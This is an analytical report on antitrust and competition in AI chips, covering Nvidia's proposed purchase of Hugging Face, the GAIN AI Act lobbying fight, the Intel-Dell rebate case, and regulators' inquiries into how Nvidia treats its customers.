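A developer who finds a model on Hugging Face has to decide where to run it. Nvidia could preselect its own chips on the page where customers set up hosting, put clouds that use them at the top of the list, or write the example code only for Nvidia hardware. Developers could still choose something else, but many would probably accept a default that works.

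Nvidia could do more harm through software support. A new model often needs code changes before it runs well on a particular chip. If Hugging Face's engineers had the Nvidia version ready on the day of a model's release and the Trainium version six weeks later, developers who wanted the newest models would have a good reason to avoid Trainium. Nvidia could cause such a delay by assigning fewer engineers to the work for other chips, without removing anything from the platform.

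Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester quoted by SiliconANGLE, expects that owning the platform would also let Nvidia see which models, datasets and designs are becoming popular weeks before the technology press reports on them. That could help Nvidia decide what its next chip should do well. Nvidia could also get more sensitive information about competitors, because a chip designer that wants support ready on launch day may have to tell Hugging Face about its chip beforehand, much as Arm's customers shared their plans with Arm.

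The financial temptation is strong because Hugging Face is so small beside Nvidia. At the latest quarterly rate, Nvidia sells about $430 billion of data center products a year, with a gross margin of about 75%. Raising those sales by 0.05% would add more gross profit than Hugging Face's annual revenue.

But while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell nearly everything it gets from its manufacturers, so steering more developers toward its chips would add little to its sales. Doing so could also drive away the users who make Hugging Face worth $12.9 billion. Developers can download open models and host them elsewhere, and they can legally copy Hugging Face's open-source libraries and maintain their own versions. Moving 18 million users to another platform would be much harder, so a small, gradual bias is a more realistic danger than excluding other chips outright.

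### Nvidia's promise and how to enforce it

Huang promised that developers would be free to choose their models, clouds and chips, and that Hugging Face would continue to support "multi-cloud and multi-accelerator development" (accelerators here are AI chips). He also wrote that the platform would not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, businesses use the platform to assess models and to move AI work from development into deployment, so continued support for other chips and clouds would preserve their flexibility.

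The promise does not cover most of the methods just described. Nvidia could support every chip but support its own chips first. It could let customers choose any cloud but make one the default. The announcement also contains no commitment about who inside Nvidia may see Hugging Face's data.

A promise made in a blog post is also hard to enforce. The Justice Department could turn it into a binding settlement, and a federal judge could then punish violations. If the European Commission reviewed the deal, it could require similar commitments before approving it and fine Nvidia up to 10% of its worldwide revenue for breaking them. Without a settlement, an authority would have to bring a new case after the damage had begun. Amazon and Google could partly protect themselves by signing long support contracts with Hugging Face before the sale closes, but those contracts wouldn't help a smaller chip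 company.

A useful settlement would need to cover release dates, default settings, the number of engineers assigned to other chips, and access to data. Outsiders could check some of this more easily than they could have checked Nvidia's promises about Arm. Hugging Face develops its main libraries in public, so anyone can see when support for a chip arrives and compare its speed with Nvidia's. But outsiders couldn't see whether an Nvidia salesperson had looked at a customer's activity on the platform.

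Nvidia can cite the Commission's 2018 decision to let Microsoft buy GitHub, a platform for sharing software code, without conditions. The Commission reasoned that making GitHub less open would hurt Microsoft's own investment, because developers would leave. The comparison has some force, but Microsoft had strong competitors in cloud computing at the time, while Nvidia is probably dominant in AI chips, the product it would be favoring. Developers could also leave GitHub if they noticed a problem, but they might not notice that a library ran slightly below its potential speed on a chip they had never tried.

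### The reviews in Washington and Europe

Citing two unnamed people, Reuters reported on October 28, 2026 that the Justice Department was asking how Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would affect competition. According to Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, officials wanted to know whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for ..." and use the platform to hurt rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026).

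The department declined to comment on the inquiry but told reporters that it would continue to prioritize the advancement of "Super Intelligence", the White House's term for AI. That might mean it is reluctant to obstruct Nvidia, or it might mean very little. It is unclear from the reports whether the department has issued a second request, though Nvidia's expected closing date leaves time for one.

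The department's inquiry also covers Run:ai and SchedMD, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. SchedMD makes open-source software that schedules work on supercomputers. Nvidia bought it in 2025 and promised to keep the software open. Together with Hugging Face, these purchases could give Nvidia influence over both the software that assigns work to chips and the platform where developers choose their models. Officials may learn more from how Nvidia has treated Run:ai and SchedMD since buying them than from what it promises about Hugging Face. The questions about these deals are part of a wider inquiry into how Nvidia sells its chips.

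Hugging Face's revenue is too low to trigger an automatic review by the European Commission. The ten civil society groups that asked European authorities to investigate argued that Europe might replace its dependence on foreign models with dependence on Nvidia's chips. Bologa also reports that European regulators are scrutinizing Nvidia's promise of openness, but as of early December 2026 no European authority is publicly known to have opened a formal merger review. France's competition authority has a separate investigation into Nvidia, which it described in July as almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*).

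Italy or another country with a call-in power could refer the Hugging Face deal to the Commission, as Italy did with Run:ai. The December ruling may prevent such referrals, but Germany could offer another route. Its merger rules can cover a deal if the price is high enough and the target does enough business in Germany. Wilson Sonsini put the price threshold at €400 million in late 2024. The German authority dropped its review of Microsoft and Inflection because Inflection had too few German users. If Hugging Face has enough, Germany could review the deal under its ordinary rules or refer it to the Commission without using a call-in power. The Commission might therefore still review the deal even if Nvidia wins the Run:ai case.

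European authorities can also act after a deal has closed. Under the 2023 Towercast judgment, a national authority can treat a small acquisition by a dominant company as an abuse of its position. Nvidia could therefore complete the purchase without a European merger review and still face a case later, though separating the companies would be harder by then.

### What the cloud companies stand to gain or lose

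Amazon and Google would be paid if the sale went through, assuming they still hold their shares. Verdict reports that both invested in Hugging Face's 2023 funding round, as did IBM and Nvidia. It doesn't name Microsoft among the investors, and no Microsoft stake is publicly known.

The amounts are probably small for these companies. The round raised $235 million and valued Hugging Face at $4.5 billion, so its investors together bought about 5% of the company. At Nvidia's price, that 5% would be worth around $675 million if later share issues had not diluted it. Amazon and Google would each receive part of this, and they would still own their shares if the authorities blocked the deal. By comparison, a 1% fall in Amazon's chip revenue would cost it more than $250 million a year.

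Amazon's shares could also discourage it from objecting because startup investors often sign agreements that require them to support a sale once the main shareholders have approved it. Amazon could still answer the Justice Department's questions truthfully under such an agreement, but its lawyers might advise against campaigning publicly to block the deal. The terms of Hugging Face's agreements aren't public.

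Amazon and Google also use Hugging Face to make their own chips easier to adopt. Amazon has worked with Hugging Face on Optimum Neuron, a library that lets developers run Hugging Face models on Amazon's Trainium chips without rewriting much code. Google announced a partnership with Hugging Face in January 2024 that included support for its TPUs. Microsoft offers Hugging Face models on its cloud, but it has used its Maia chips mainly for its own services, so it has fewer outside chip customers to lose.

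There are no public figures on how many customers reach Trainium or TPUs through Hugging Face. The largest customers don't need its help. Anthropic, for example, has engineers who write software for both chips. Hugging Face matters more for smaller companies that can't afford such a team, and Amazon will need more of those customers when it begins selling Trainium chips directly in late 2027. Amazon's reason to object to Nvidia buying Hugging Face should therefore grow over the next few years, while its reason to object to Nvidia buying AMD should shrink.

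Cloud companies may have another reason to dislike the deal, one their customers would not share. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) quotes an estimate that seven companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, provide about 70% of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia could reduce its dependence on them by using Hugging Face to send developers to smaller clouds. According to the same analysis, more competition among clouds and model developers would lower their prices and leave more of the profit for Nvidia.

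In the earlier two-cloud example, a third cloud with the same costs would lower the price from 60 to 55 and each cloud's profit from 400 to 225. But Nvidia would sell 45 chips instead of 40, and consumer surplus would rise from 800 to 1,012.5, so an objection from the two original clouds would go against their customers' interests.

Users would keep their gain only if Nvidia didn't take it back through higher chip prices. In the example, raising the price of a chip by 22%, from 30 to about 36.7, would cancel the whole benefit. Nvidia could do that more easily if Hugging Face's software had made it harder for developers to switch to other chips. An official would therefore have to ask a cloud company whether it feared losing customers to cheaper clouds or losing the ability to offer them a cheaper chip. Only the second would be a good reason to stop the deal.

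The news reports on the deal and the Justice Department's inquiry mention no objection from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, though the companies may have answered officials' questions in confidence. Amazon and Google have the strongest reason to ask for binding guarantees, which would protect their chips and still let them collect their share of the sale price. Microsoft has no known shares to sell, but if it objected, it would have to explain why Nvidia should not own a developer platform when Microsoft owns GitHub.

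## The GAIN AI Act: Amazon and Microsoft lobby against Nvidia

In November 2025, Amazon and Microsoft were reportedly supporting a bill in Congress that Nvidia was trying to stop. The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have made chip companies serve American buyers before selling advanced AI chips to China. Their reported support is rare evidence of how Nvidia's largest customers act in Washington when their interests conflict with Nvidia's, though the bill did not concern mergers.

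### What the bill would have required

The bill would have added conditions to the export licenses that companies need to sell advanced chips to China and about two dozen other "countries of concern", giving American buyers a right of first refusal. The Senate version of November 6, the U.S. Congress' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), would have required a seller to announce publicly that the chips were available and wait at least 15 business days for American buyers to come forward. The seller would then have had to give preference to any who did, provided they took real steps toward completing the purchase within another 15 business days.

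The seller would also have had to certify that it had no backlog of American orders, that it could not reasonably foresee the export causing one within 12 months, and that it was not offering foreign buyers better terms. Officials would have had to deny a license to any seller that did not certify this. The backlog test also counted orders for comparable chips that used similar production capacity, so a backlog of American orders for Nvidia's newest chips could have blocked the export of an older chip that no American buyer wanted.

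The bill covered data center chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. This score combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, and an H100 scores nearly 16,000. The bill also covered less powerful chips if they had enough performance for their area or could move at least 1,400 gigabytes of data per second. The data-transfer threshold would have covered the H20, which Nvidia designed for China to stay within earlier limits.

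Two exceptions mattered to cloud companies. The certification rules did not apply to chips that a company designed and made only for its own use. A "trusted United States person" could also send chips to any country other than a country of concern without the usual license, as long as it kept ownership and control of them. To qualify, a company had to meet security standards, pass annual audits and keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company.

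### Who took which side

Most of what is publicly known about the customers' positions comes from a Wall Street Journal report of November 13, 2025, which relied on unnamed sources. According to BusinessWorld's summary, *Amazon, Microsoft back effort to restrict Nvidia's exports to China, WSJ reports*, Microsoft had publicly supported the bill, and officials at Amazon's cloud unit had privately told Senate staff that they supported it too. The evidence for Amazon's position is therefore weaker.

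The Journal also named Anthropic as a supporter. Anthropic's lobbying report for the third quarter of 2025 lists the bill but not Anthropic's position on it, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Business Recorder's version of the same story (2025) reports that Google and Meta had not taken a position.

Nvidia openly opposed the bill. It said it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and warned that the bill would distort the global chip market and reduce the computing power available to researchers and other customers. The argument about reduced computing power is weak during a shortage, because the bill would change who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia can make.

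Nvidia also denied that chips were scarce. But the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out in a letter to Senate leaders that Huang had told investors in August that "everything's sold out" (ARI, 2025). The group added that if Nvidia had enough chips for American buyers, the bill would not stop it from exporting the rest.

The chip industry's trade association objected that no company could safely sign the certificate. Its president, Neuffer (2025), argued that any American could halt an export indefinitely just by expressing interest, and that ordinary production times might count as a backlog. Neuffer was criticizing the September text, reproduced in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), which required sellers to announce prices and quantities and required licenses for exports to many countries that were not countries of concern.

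The November version addressed several of these complaints. It counted only formal orders toward a backlog, let sellers keep prices and customers' names confidential, and excluded chips for game consoles. It did not define a normal wait, so if every buyer waits a year, an official could call that either a standard delivery time or a backlog.

### What the companies spent on lobbying

Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg. Amazon spent $17.89 million, Google's parent company Alphabet $13.10 million and Microsoft $9.36 million. Issue One, an advocacy group, puts Microsoft's total at $10.1 million.

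According to Legis1, Nvidia's lobbying spending peaked at $1.9 million in the third quarter, when the Senate was considering the bill. AMD, which also sells chips the bill would have covered, raised its spending from $1.1 million to $1.5 million that quarter.

These totals don't show how much each company spent on the GAIN AI Act. Senator Jim Banks, the bill's lead sponsor, told Huang at a December 2026 hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against it. But Nvidia spent about that much on all its lobbying in 2025, and Quiver Quantitative's copy of its fourth-quarter filing also lists another chip bill, quantum computing, energy and workforce development. Amazon's and Microsoft's totals are just as broad, so they don't show that supporters outspent Nvidia on this bill.

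### What Amazon and Microsoft stood to gain

The obvious benefit to Amazon and Microsoft was priority during a shortage. In the earlier two-cloud example, a shortage held each cloud to 15 units, the price was 70 and each earned 450. If the bill redirected enough chips from China to supply four more units, the price would fall to 66 and consumer surplus would rise from 450 to 578. If the clouds split the extra chips evenly, each would earn 442, slightly less than before. If cloud A got all the extra chips, it would earn 494 and cloud B would earn only 390.

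In this example, users gain however the clouds divide the chips, but a cloud gains only if it gets clearly more than half of them. In a more severe shortage, both clouds could gain from an even split. The bill would not have guaranteed any cloud a particular share, because it barred officials from choosing among American buyers. Nvidia would still have decided who got the chips, so it could have punished a customer for supporting the bill.

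However, the two companies may have been limited by power or space rather than chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quotes Amazon's chief executive as saying in late October that "maybe the bottleneck is power". Microsoft's finance chief said that month that the company had been short of space or power for several years, not chips. Priority access to chips gives little benefit to a cloud provider that can't power or house more of them. The two companies may still have wanted priority in case chips became their main constraint later.

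The exemption for trusted companies fits those statements better. In 2025, American companies needed licenses to send advanced chips to several countries besides China, including the United Arab Emirates, even for their own data centers. With the exemption, Amazon or Microsoft could have built data centers more quickly wherever power was available. Foreign cloud providers competing with them in the same country would still have needed licenses.

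investingLive (2025) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic favored this clause. The September amendment did not contain it, but the House bill of October 31, also called the *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, did, two weeks before the Journal reported Amazon's support. The timing would fit a request from the cloud companies but doesn't prove that they made one.

Amazon and Microsoft may also have wanted to slow down their Chinese competitors. Chinese cloud companies that can't get Nvidia chips are weaker rivals in other countries. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers and would benefit in the same way.

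Google's silence roughly fits its large supply of TPUs, which gave it less need for priority on Nvidia's chips. Meta's silence is harder to explain, because it buys many chips and runs data centers abroad, so it had similar reasons to support the bill. This suggests that a company's position also depended on something besides its chip supply, perhaps its relations with the White House.

### Who would have paid

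Chinese buyers would have waited longer or gone without chips. Nvidia's losses would have depended on the shortage. As long as it could sell every chip in the United States, it would have lost mainly any premium Chinese customers would have paid and its position in their market.

Brookings argues that the bill would also have lowered the price of American chips. A Chinese buyer would offer less if an American could take over the deal at the last minute, and foreign chipmakers could use the public notices in their own negotiations. This is a cost to Nvidia and AMD, but Brookings also counts lower prices within the United States as harm. American buyers would benefit from those, and their customers might too once supply caught up. Brookings discloses that Amazon and Microsoft are among its donors, though its article opposes the bill they supported.

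*The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), calls the bill protectionism. It argues that paperwork could delay deliveries to all customers, including Americans, and that lower foreign revenue would leave less money for developing new chips. It doesn't estimate the size of either effect. Nvidia has high margins and could probably absorb the lost revenue. AMD has less money to spare, so the bill might have weakened the main alternative to Nvidia.

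Supporters said the main beneficiaries would be small buyers. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage*, Warren, a co-sponsor, said startups and small businesses should not have to wait behind China's technology giants. ARI's letter argued that shortages push smaller American buyers to the back of the queue. But the bill gave those buyers priority only over foreign buyers, not over American companies such as Microsoft, and its deadline for completing a purchase would have favored companies with money ready. Startups would have benefited mostly as cloud customers, if the extra chips lowered rental prices.

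### Supply for themselves, not more sellers

Amazon and Microsoft supported the bill despite any fear of Nvidia they may have had. Microsoft did so publicly even though it depended on Nvidia more than Amazon or Google did, which suggests it thought retaliation was unlikely or would hurt it less than the bill would help. Accounts of the episode contain no mention of retaliation. Amazon supported the bill privately, which could reflect some fear of Nvidia but could equally reflect caution about the White House, which opposed the bill.

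Amazon and Microsoft wanted better access to existing chips. The bill would not have created another chip seller or limited what Nvidia could charge American customers. It applied to AMD as well as Nvidia, so it gave buyers no new way to use one seller to get better terms from the other. Any fall in prices for the cloud providers' own customers would have been a side effect.

The episode is therefore better evidence that Amazon and Microsoft would oppose Nvidia buying AMD than that they would do so for their users' sake. Even as evidence that they would oppose the purchase, it is limited, because supporting a bill that already had influential sponsors in both parties was probably safer than testifying in court against a supplier, and opposing a merger would gain them nothing comparable to the export exemption.

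### The bill's defeat and its successors

The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act on October 9, 2025, as part of its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. The House version did not include it, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it. In September, White House adviser David Sacks had urged Senate Republicans to drop it, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). Trivium China's *White House pushes back on chip legislation* (2025) cites a November 20 Bloomberg report that the White House was lobbying against it. Negotiators left it out of the final bill.

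The defeat helped Nvidia, but less than it seemed to, because China was itself restricting imports of Nvidia's chips, as 3DTested notes. Between December 2025 and May 2026, American officials received applications to export about 3.4 million AI chips to China and approved 880,000, according to International Business Times' *US Approved 880,000 AI Chips For China. Pentagon-Linked Firms On List* (2026). If most of these were H200s, which have about the same computing power as H100s, they would provide roughly a quarter of the computing power Microsoft owned at the end of 2025.

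Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that, despite the approvals, Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under these licenses, and that its sales of less advanced chips in China came to $2.4 billion last quarter. Those sales were about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter, so redirecting them now would do little to relieve a shortage in the United States.

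In 2026, Banks and Warren introduced a stricter bill, the *AI OVERWATCH Act*. It would ban exports of the most powerful chips to China and give Congress 30 days to review any license for less powerful ones. The bill drops the right of first refusal for American buyers and instead requires the government to certify that an export would not reduce the U.S. supply of AI chips or their memory. It keeps the exemption for trusted companies.

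The Senate's defense bill has included the measure since July. In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften it, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). On December 3, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach it to the final defense bill, along with measures on tracking exported chips and restricting sales of chipmaking equipment. According to Faisal, the current version would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress had not passed the package as of December 4. Nvidia's current position is unclear. At the December hearing, Banks told Huang that Huang now seemed to support the legislation, and Huang said he did not recall the comment.

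It is also unclear whether Amazon and Microsoft support Banks again. Neither Faisal nor Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) mentions them as supporters or opponents. They would still benefit from the exemption if it stays in the final text. But the new bill also targets Chinese companies that rent advanced chips in foreign data centers, so American cloud providers could lose some customers. Supporting the exemption but fighting the rental limits would be further evidence that Amazon and Microsoft were protecting their own businesses.

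## Intel and Dell, Nvidia and its customers: when buyers side with the dominant seller

Amazon and Microsoft reportedly supported the GAIN AI Act, although Nvidia, their main chip supplier, opposed it. But a large buyer can also profit from its supplier's dominance if it gets better terms than its competitors. Between 2002 and 2006, Intel paid the computer maker Dell $4.3 billion, and American officials alleged that the money was meant to keep Dell from using AMD's processors. Authorities in the United States and France are now examining how Nvidia treats its customers, but neither is publicly known to have accused Nvidia of making similar payments.

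### Why a buyer might want a dominant supplier

In the earlier two-cloud example, each cloud pays 30 for a chip and earns 400. Suppose a new chip seller could grow if it won A's orders, and competition would then lower the chip price to 24 for both clouds. Each cloud would earn 484, and consumer surplus would rise from 800 to 968.

The dominant seller could instead offer A alone a price of 24, on condition that A buys nothing from the newcomer. B still pays 30. A then earns 576, B earns 324, and consumer surplus is 882. A would also pay 24 per chip under competition, but it earns 92 more under the exclusive deal because B's costs stay high. Users are 86 worse off than under competition.

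The dominant seller gains too. If a chip costs 7.5 to produce, the seller earns 801 under the exclusive deal, compared with at most 726 under competition, and less if the newcomer won any sales. A could truthfully tell a regulator that its discount lowers prices, since users are better off than when both clouds paid 30. The harm is visible only when the deal is compared with the competition that never happened.

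### What Intel paid Dell

The most detailed public account of the payments is the *Complaint* (2010) by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The SEC accused Dell of misleading investors about where its profits came from, but did not accuse it of breaking antitrust law.

Dell bought all its processors from Intel. At the end of 2001, Intel began giving it a 6% rebate on top of the discounts that other large computer makers received. The rebate had passed 14% by 2006, and Intel often added lump sums when Dell was about to miss its profit targets. Intel credited the money against Dell's bills. The payments averaged about $10 per processor in early 2002 and about $69 in early 2006.

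| Dell's fiscal quarter (approximate months) | Payments from Intel | Dell's operating income | Payments as a share of operating income |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2002 | $61 million | $590 million | 10% |
| November 2003–January 2004 | $200 million | $981 million | 20% |
| November 2004–January 2005 | $368 million | $1,187 million | 31% |
| November 2005–January 2006 | $483 million | $1,246 million | 39% |
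| February–April 2006 | $723 million | $949 million | 76% |
| May–July 2006 | $460 million | $605 million | 76% |

The payments grew as AMD's products improved. In 2003 AMD released Opteron, a server processor that the SEC says nearly everyone considered better than Intel's. That year Dell discussed moving a quarter of its processor purchases to AMD and taking a stake in the company. Intel's chief executive then offered much larger payments, and the companies agreed on $258 million over four quarters. Two days after shaking hands on the deal, Dell's founder, Michael Dell, told colleagues to end the talks with AMD.

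No contract guaranteed the payments to Dell, so Intel could punish Dell by stopping them at any time without breaking an agreement. The executive who managed the relationship expected Intel to cut the rebate by about half if Dell bought from AMD, to what the executive believed Intel was paying Dell's largest competitor. In 2004 the same executive warned that Intel might also give the lost money to Dell's competitors. In the two-cloud example, A's profit falls from 576 to 400 if it only loses its discount, but to 324 if the discount goes to B instead.

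Dell also stood to lose from antitrust enforcement against Intel. After AMD sued Intel in June 2005, the executive wrote that Intel would certainly not increase the payments. They fell from $432 million to $339 million the next quarter, and Dell missed analysts' initial profit forecast. European officials had asked Dell for information about the payments in 2004, but Dell would lose hundreds of millions of dollars if they took action.

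### What happened when Dell turned to AMD

Dell planned to announce on May 4, 2006, that it would begin using AMD processors in a broad range of its computers. Intel agreed to pay Dell another $120 million that quarter and $100 million in each of the next two, and Dell canceled the announcement. Dell's profit still fell short of forecasts, and on May 18 it announced the move to AMD. Intel paid Dell $263 million less that quarter than in the previous one, and Dell's operating income fell by $344 million. According to the SEC, Dell had not yet bought a meaningful number of AMD processors, so Intel was reacting to Dell's plan rather than to lost sales.

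The cut left Intel's payments only about 5% lower than they had been two quarters earlier, because Intel had raised them so much in early 2006. Without the payments, Dell's operating income would have fallen from $763 million at the turn of the year to $226 million in early 2006, before Dell announced anything about AMD. Much of Dell's trouble therefore had a cause other than the cut, and Intel's extra money had hidden it.

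This is partly consistent with the defense. Compass Lexecon's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Dell Inc. and Michael Dell* (2010) describes a report by one of the consultancy's experts, who found no systematic relationship between the size of Intel's discounts and Dell's profits, and no share price reaction when Dell disclosed that it would buy from AMD. The second finding is weaker evidence because investors didn't know how large the discounts were.

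The 76% figure also doesn't mean that switching would have cost Dell three quarters of its profit, because Dell expected to keep some of the rebate if it switched and could have sold computers with better processors. Dell also may not have kept all the money. About $3.4 billion was a percentage of its spending, which lowered the cost of each extra computer and gave Dell a reason to charge less. The remaining $881 million came as lump sums, which gave it no reason to lower prices.

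No court tested this account. The company and its founder settled without admitting or denying the allegations, as Dell (2010) announced.

### New York's lawsuit against Intel

New York's attorney general had sued Intel over the payments in November 2009. The complaint also alleged that IBM dropped an AMD-based server in return for $130 million and that Hewlett-Packard (HP) agreed to keep AMD-based computers to 5% of its sales, according to eWeek.

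One email in the complaint suggests that Intel was compensating Dell for having to sell weaker products. In 2005 Michael Dell complained to Intel's chief executive, Paul Otellini, about losing ground to competitors. Otellini replied that Intel was giving Dell more than $1 billion a year, which Dell's own team had judged enough to make up for the problem, according to Channel Insider's *Intel Accused of Kickbacks in Antitrust Suit*. Another email, from 2004, suggests that Dell also feared Intel, with a Dell executive worrying that Intel's leaders were "prepared for jihad" if Dell used AMD chips, Reuters (2009) reported. IBM and HP declined to comment on the lawsuit, and Dell did not return a call.

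Intel responded that the attorney general had taken emails out of context and ignored testimony that contradicted them. A court greatly narrowed the case in December 2011, and the two sides then agreed to end it. Intel paid $6.5 million toward the state's costs, admitted nothing and did not have to change how it did business. The emails are good evidence of what Dell's executives feared, but the lawsuit never established that Intel broke the law.

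### What the European courts accepted

In May 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for two practices. The Commission said Intel had given Dell, HP and two other computer makers rebates on condition that they bought all or most of their processors from Intel, and had made similar payments to a European retailer. It also said Intel had paid HP, Acer and Lenovo to cancel, delay or restrict particular AMD-based products, which EU lawyers call a naked restriction.

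The EU's General Court upheld the decision in 2014. But in 2017 the Court of Justice sent the case back, because the lower court had not considered Intel's arguments about whether the rebates could drive out a competitor as efficient as Intel.

That depends largely on how much of the buyer's business a competitor could win. Suppose a buyer needs 100 chips at a list price of 30, and gets 6 off every chip if it buys from nobody else. It pays 2,400. A new competitor can supply only 20 chips. If the buyer takes those 20, it loses the discount on the other 80 and still pays 2,400 for them, so the competitor would have to give its chips away. If the competitor could supply 50, it could charge up to 18 each. An equally efficient competitor with a production cost of 7.5 per chip would therefore lose money competing for 20 chips but could profitably compete for 50. If the buyer expected to lose only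 half its discount, as Dell did, even the competitor with 20 chips could charge 12 each.

In January 2022 the General Court ruled that the Commission had not proved that the rebates could have this effect, and canceled the whole fine. In Dell's case, the court found too little support for the Commission's estimate of how much of Dell's business was open to competition. The Court of Justice upheld the ruling in October 2024, but neither court found that the rebates had been harmless.

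The European courts have accepted that Intel paid HP, Acer and Lenovo to hold back AMD products, which the Commission called "naked restrictions", but the Commission's finding about Dell no longer stands. The Commission imposed a new fine of €376 million for the naked restrictions in 2023. In December 2025, in what appears to be the latest ruling, the General Court upheld that decision but cut the fine to about €237 million.

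In the United States, Intel settled with the FTC in 2010 without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed not to reward computer makers for buying only from Intel or punish them for buying from a competitor. The FTC got these limits without having to prove how much of a buyer's business was open to competition, so a similar settlement might be the quickest remedy if officials found that Nvidia had punished customers.

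### What officials are asking about Nvidia

The Justice Department's inquiry into Nvidia began under President Biden and continued under President Trump. According to EconoTimes, Reuters reported on October 28, 2026, citing two unnamed people, that the inquiry covers Nvidia's investments, acquisitions and sales practices, and whether Nvidia pressured customers. The department is separately asking whether Nvidia structured the Groq deal to avoid a merger review.

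Officials also reportedly want to know whether Nvidia offered customers larger chip allocations if they bought its networking equipment and Groq processors. 鲍 attributes this to unnamed people in press reports but doesn't name the outlet they spoke to. Stan's and EconoTimes' summaries of the Reuters report don't mention the question, so it is unclear whether it came from Reuters.

An earlier report described conduct closer to what Intel was accused of. In September 2024 Bloomberg, also citing unnamed people, reported that officials were concerned that Nvidia penalized buyers that didn't use its AI chips exclusively. It also reported that the Justice Department had sent Nvidia a subpoena. Nvidia denied receiving one and said that it "wins on merit" and that its customers can choose whatever suits them best. It declined to comment on the October 2026 report. In mid-November, the antitrust investigation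 was still one of three Justice Department proceedings that could affect Nvidia, according to an article by Seyfferth (2026) on the German site Dr. Web, which summarizes a report by Semafor.

France's competition authority carried out a surprise inspection in the graphics card industry in September 2023. It did not name the company, but press reports identified Nvidia, which later confirmed in its financial filings that the authority had collected information from it. The authority has not published any allegations against Nvidia, so the best guide to its concerns is its June 2024 report on generative AI, which mentioned the industry's dependence on CUDA, the risk that chip suppliers might restrict supply or treat customers unequally, and Nvidia's investments in cloud companies such as CoreWeave. In July 2024 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that the authority was preparing charges.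 Two years later the authority described its work as almost complete, but no charges are publicly known as of early December 2026.

### Discounts and financing for favored clouds

There is no public evidence that Nvidia pays a large cloud company to avoid other chips. Hyperscalers seem to get discounts of 5% to 10% that neoclouds don't, but the hyperscalers' size could explain that. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use their own chips, and Microsoft has also bought many from AMD, so none of them has an exclusive relationship with Nvidia like Dell's with Intel.

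Cloud providers also depend less on any one supplier's discounts, so the threat that worked on Dell would be much weaker against Microsoft. If Microsoft still accounts for a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue, losing a discount worth 10% of its purchases would cost it about $2 billion a quarter. That is less than 6% of its operating income in the quarter to September 2025, which was about $38 billion, and Microsoft would spread the cost over the years it uses the chips.

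CoreWeave is a better comparison. Nvidia first invested in it in 2023 and put in another $2 billion in January 2026. In September 2025 Nvidia also agreed to buy, through April 2032, any computing power that CoreWeave could not sell to others, under an order initially worth $6.3 billion. Such a guarantee makes it easier to borrow money for new data centers. No known term of the agreement forbids CoreWeave from buying AMD's chips, but Nvidia's support gives it a reason not to.

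Nvidia also reportedly paused revenue-sharing finance for neoclouds in August 2026 over antitrust concerns. In such deals, the supplier typically charges less upfront and takes a share of the cloud's rental income later. This can help a small company that can't afford many chips, but it also gives the supplier a stake in which clouds succeed. If a unit of computing rents for 60 and the supplier takes 10%, the supplier earns 6 more whenever a customer moves from an ordinary cloud to a revenue-sharing one, even though it sells no extra chips. That would give it a reason to deliver chips to revenue-sharing clouds first.

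Intel's largest payments strengthened one of its biggest customers, which was already a strong company. Nvidia's financing goes to neoclouds, smaller companies that compete with its biggest customers, so it may well increase competition in cloud computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could object to the financing just because it helps their competitors. A better complaint would be that neoclouds with Nvidia's money can't freely choose another chip.

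### Priority during a shortage

When chips are scarce, an early delivery can be worth more than a discount. In the earlier shortage example, clouds A and B each have 15 chips and earn 450, and users pay 70 per unit. If Nvidia moves five chips from B to A, A earns 600 and B earns 300. Users still pay 70 because the total supply has not changed, so priority mainly moves profit from one cloud to another, at least in the short run.

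It can also help Nvidia sell other products. If A could get those five chips only by buying Nvidia's networking equipment, and that equipment cost 50 more than the alternative A preferred, A would still be 100 better off, so it would accept and have little reason to complain. B and the companies that make competing equipment would lose out.

But Nvidia could collect the same money by charging more for its chips, so it would need another reason to tie the products together. It might want to establish Groq's processors quickly, before makers of other inference chips win enough customers to become serious rivals. Its reason could also be harmless, since chips and networking equipment from one company may work better together. The Justice Department would need to know whether customers wanted the equipment, and whether those that refused it waited longer for chips.

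Neoclouds would benefit most from priority access to Nvidia's chips, because their business depends on offering new chips early. CoreWeave's early access to the Vera Rubin NVL72 doesn't prove favoritism, since Nvidia may have chosen CoreWeave because its data centers were ready. Microsoft would gain more from early deliveries than Google would, because Microsoft depends more on Nvidia.

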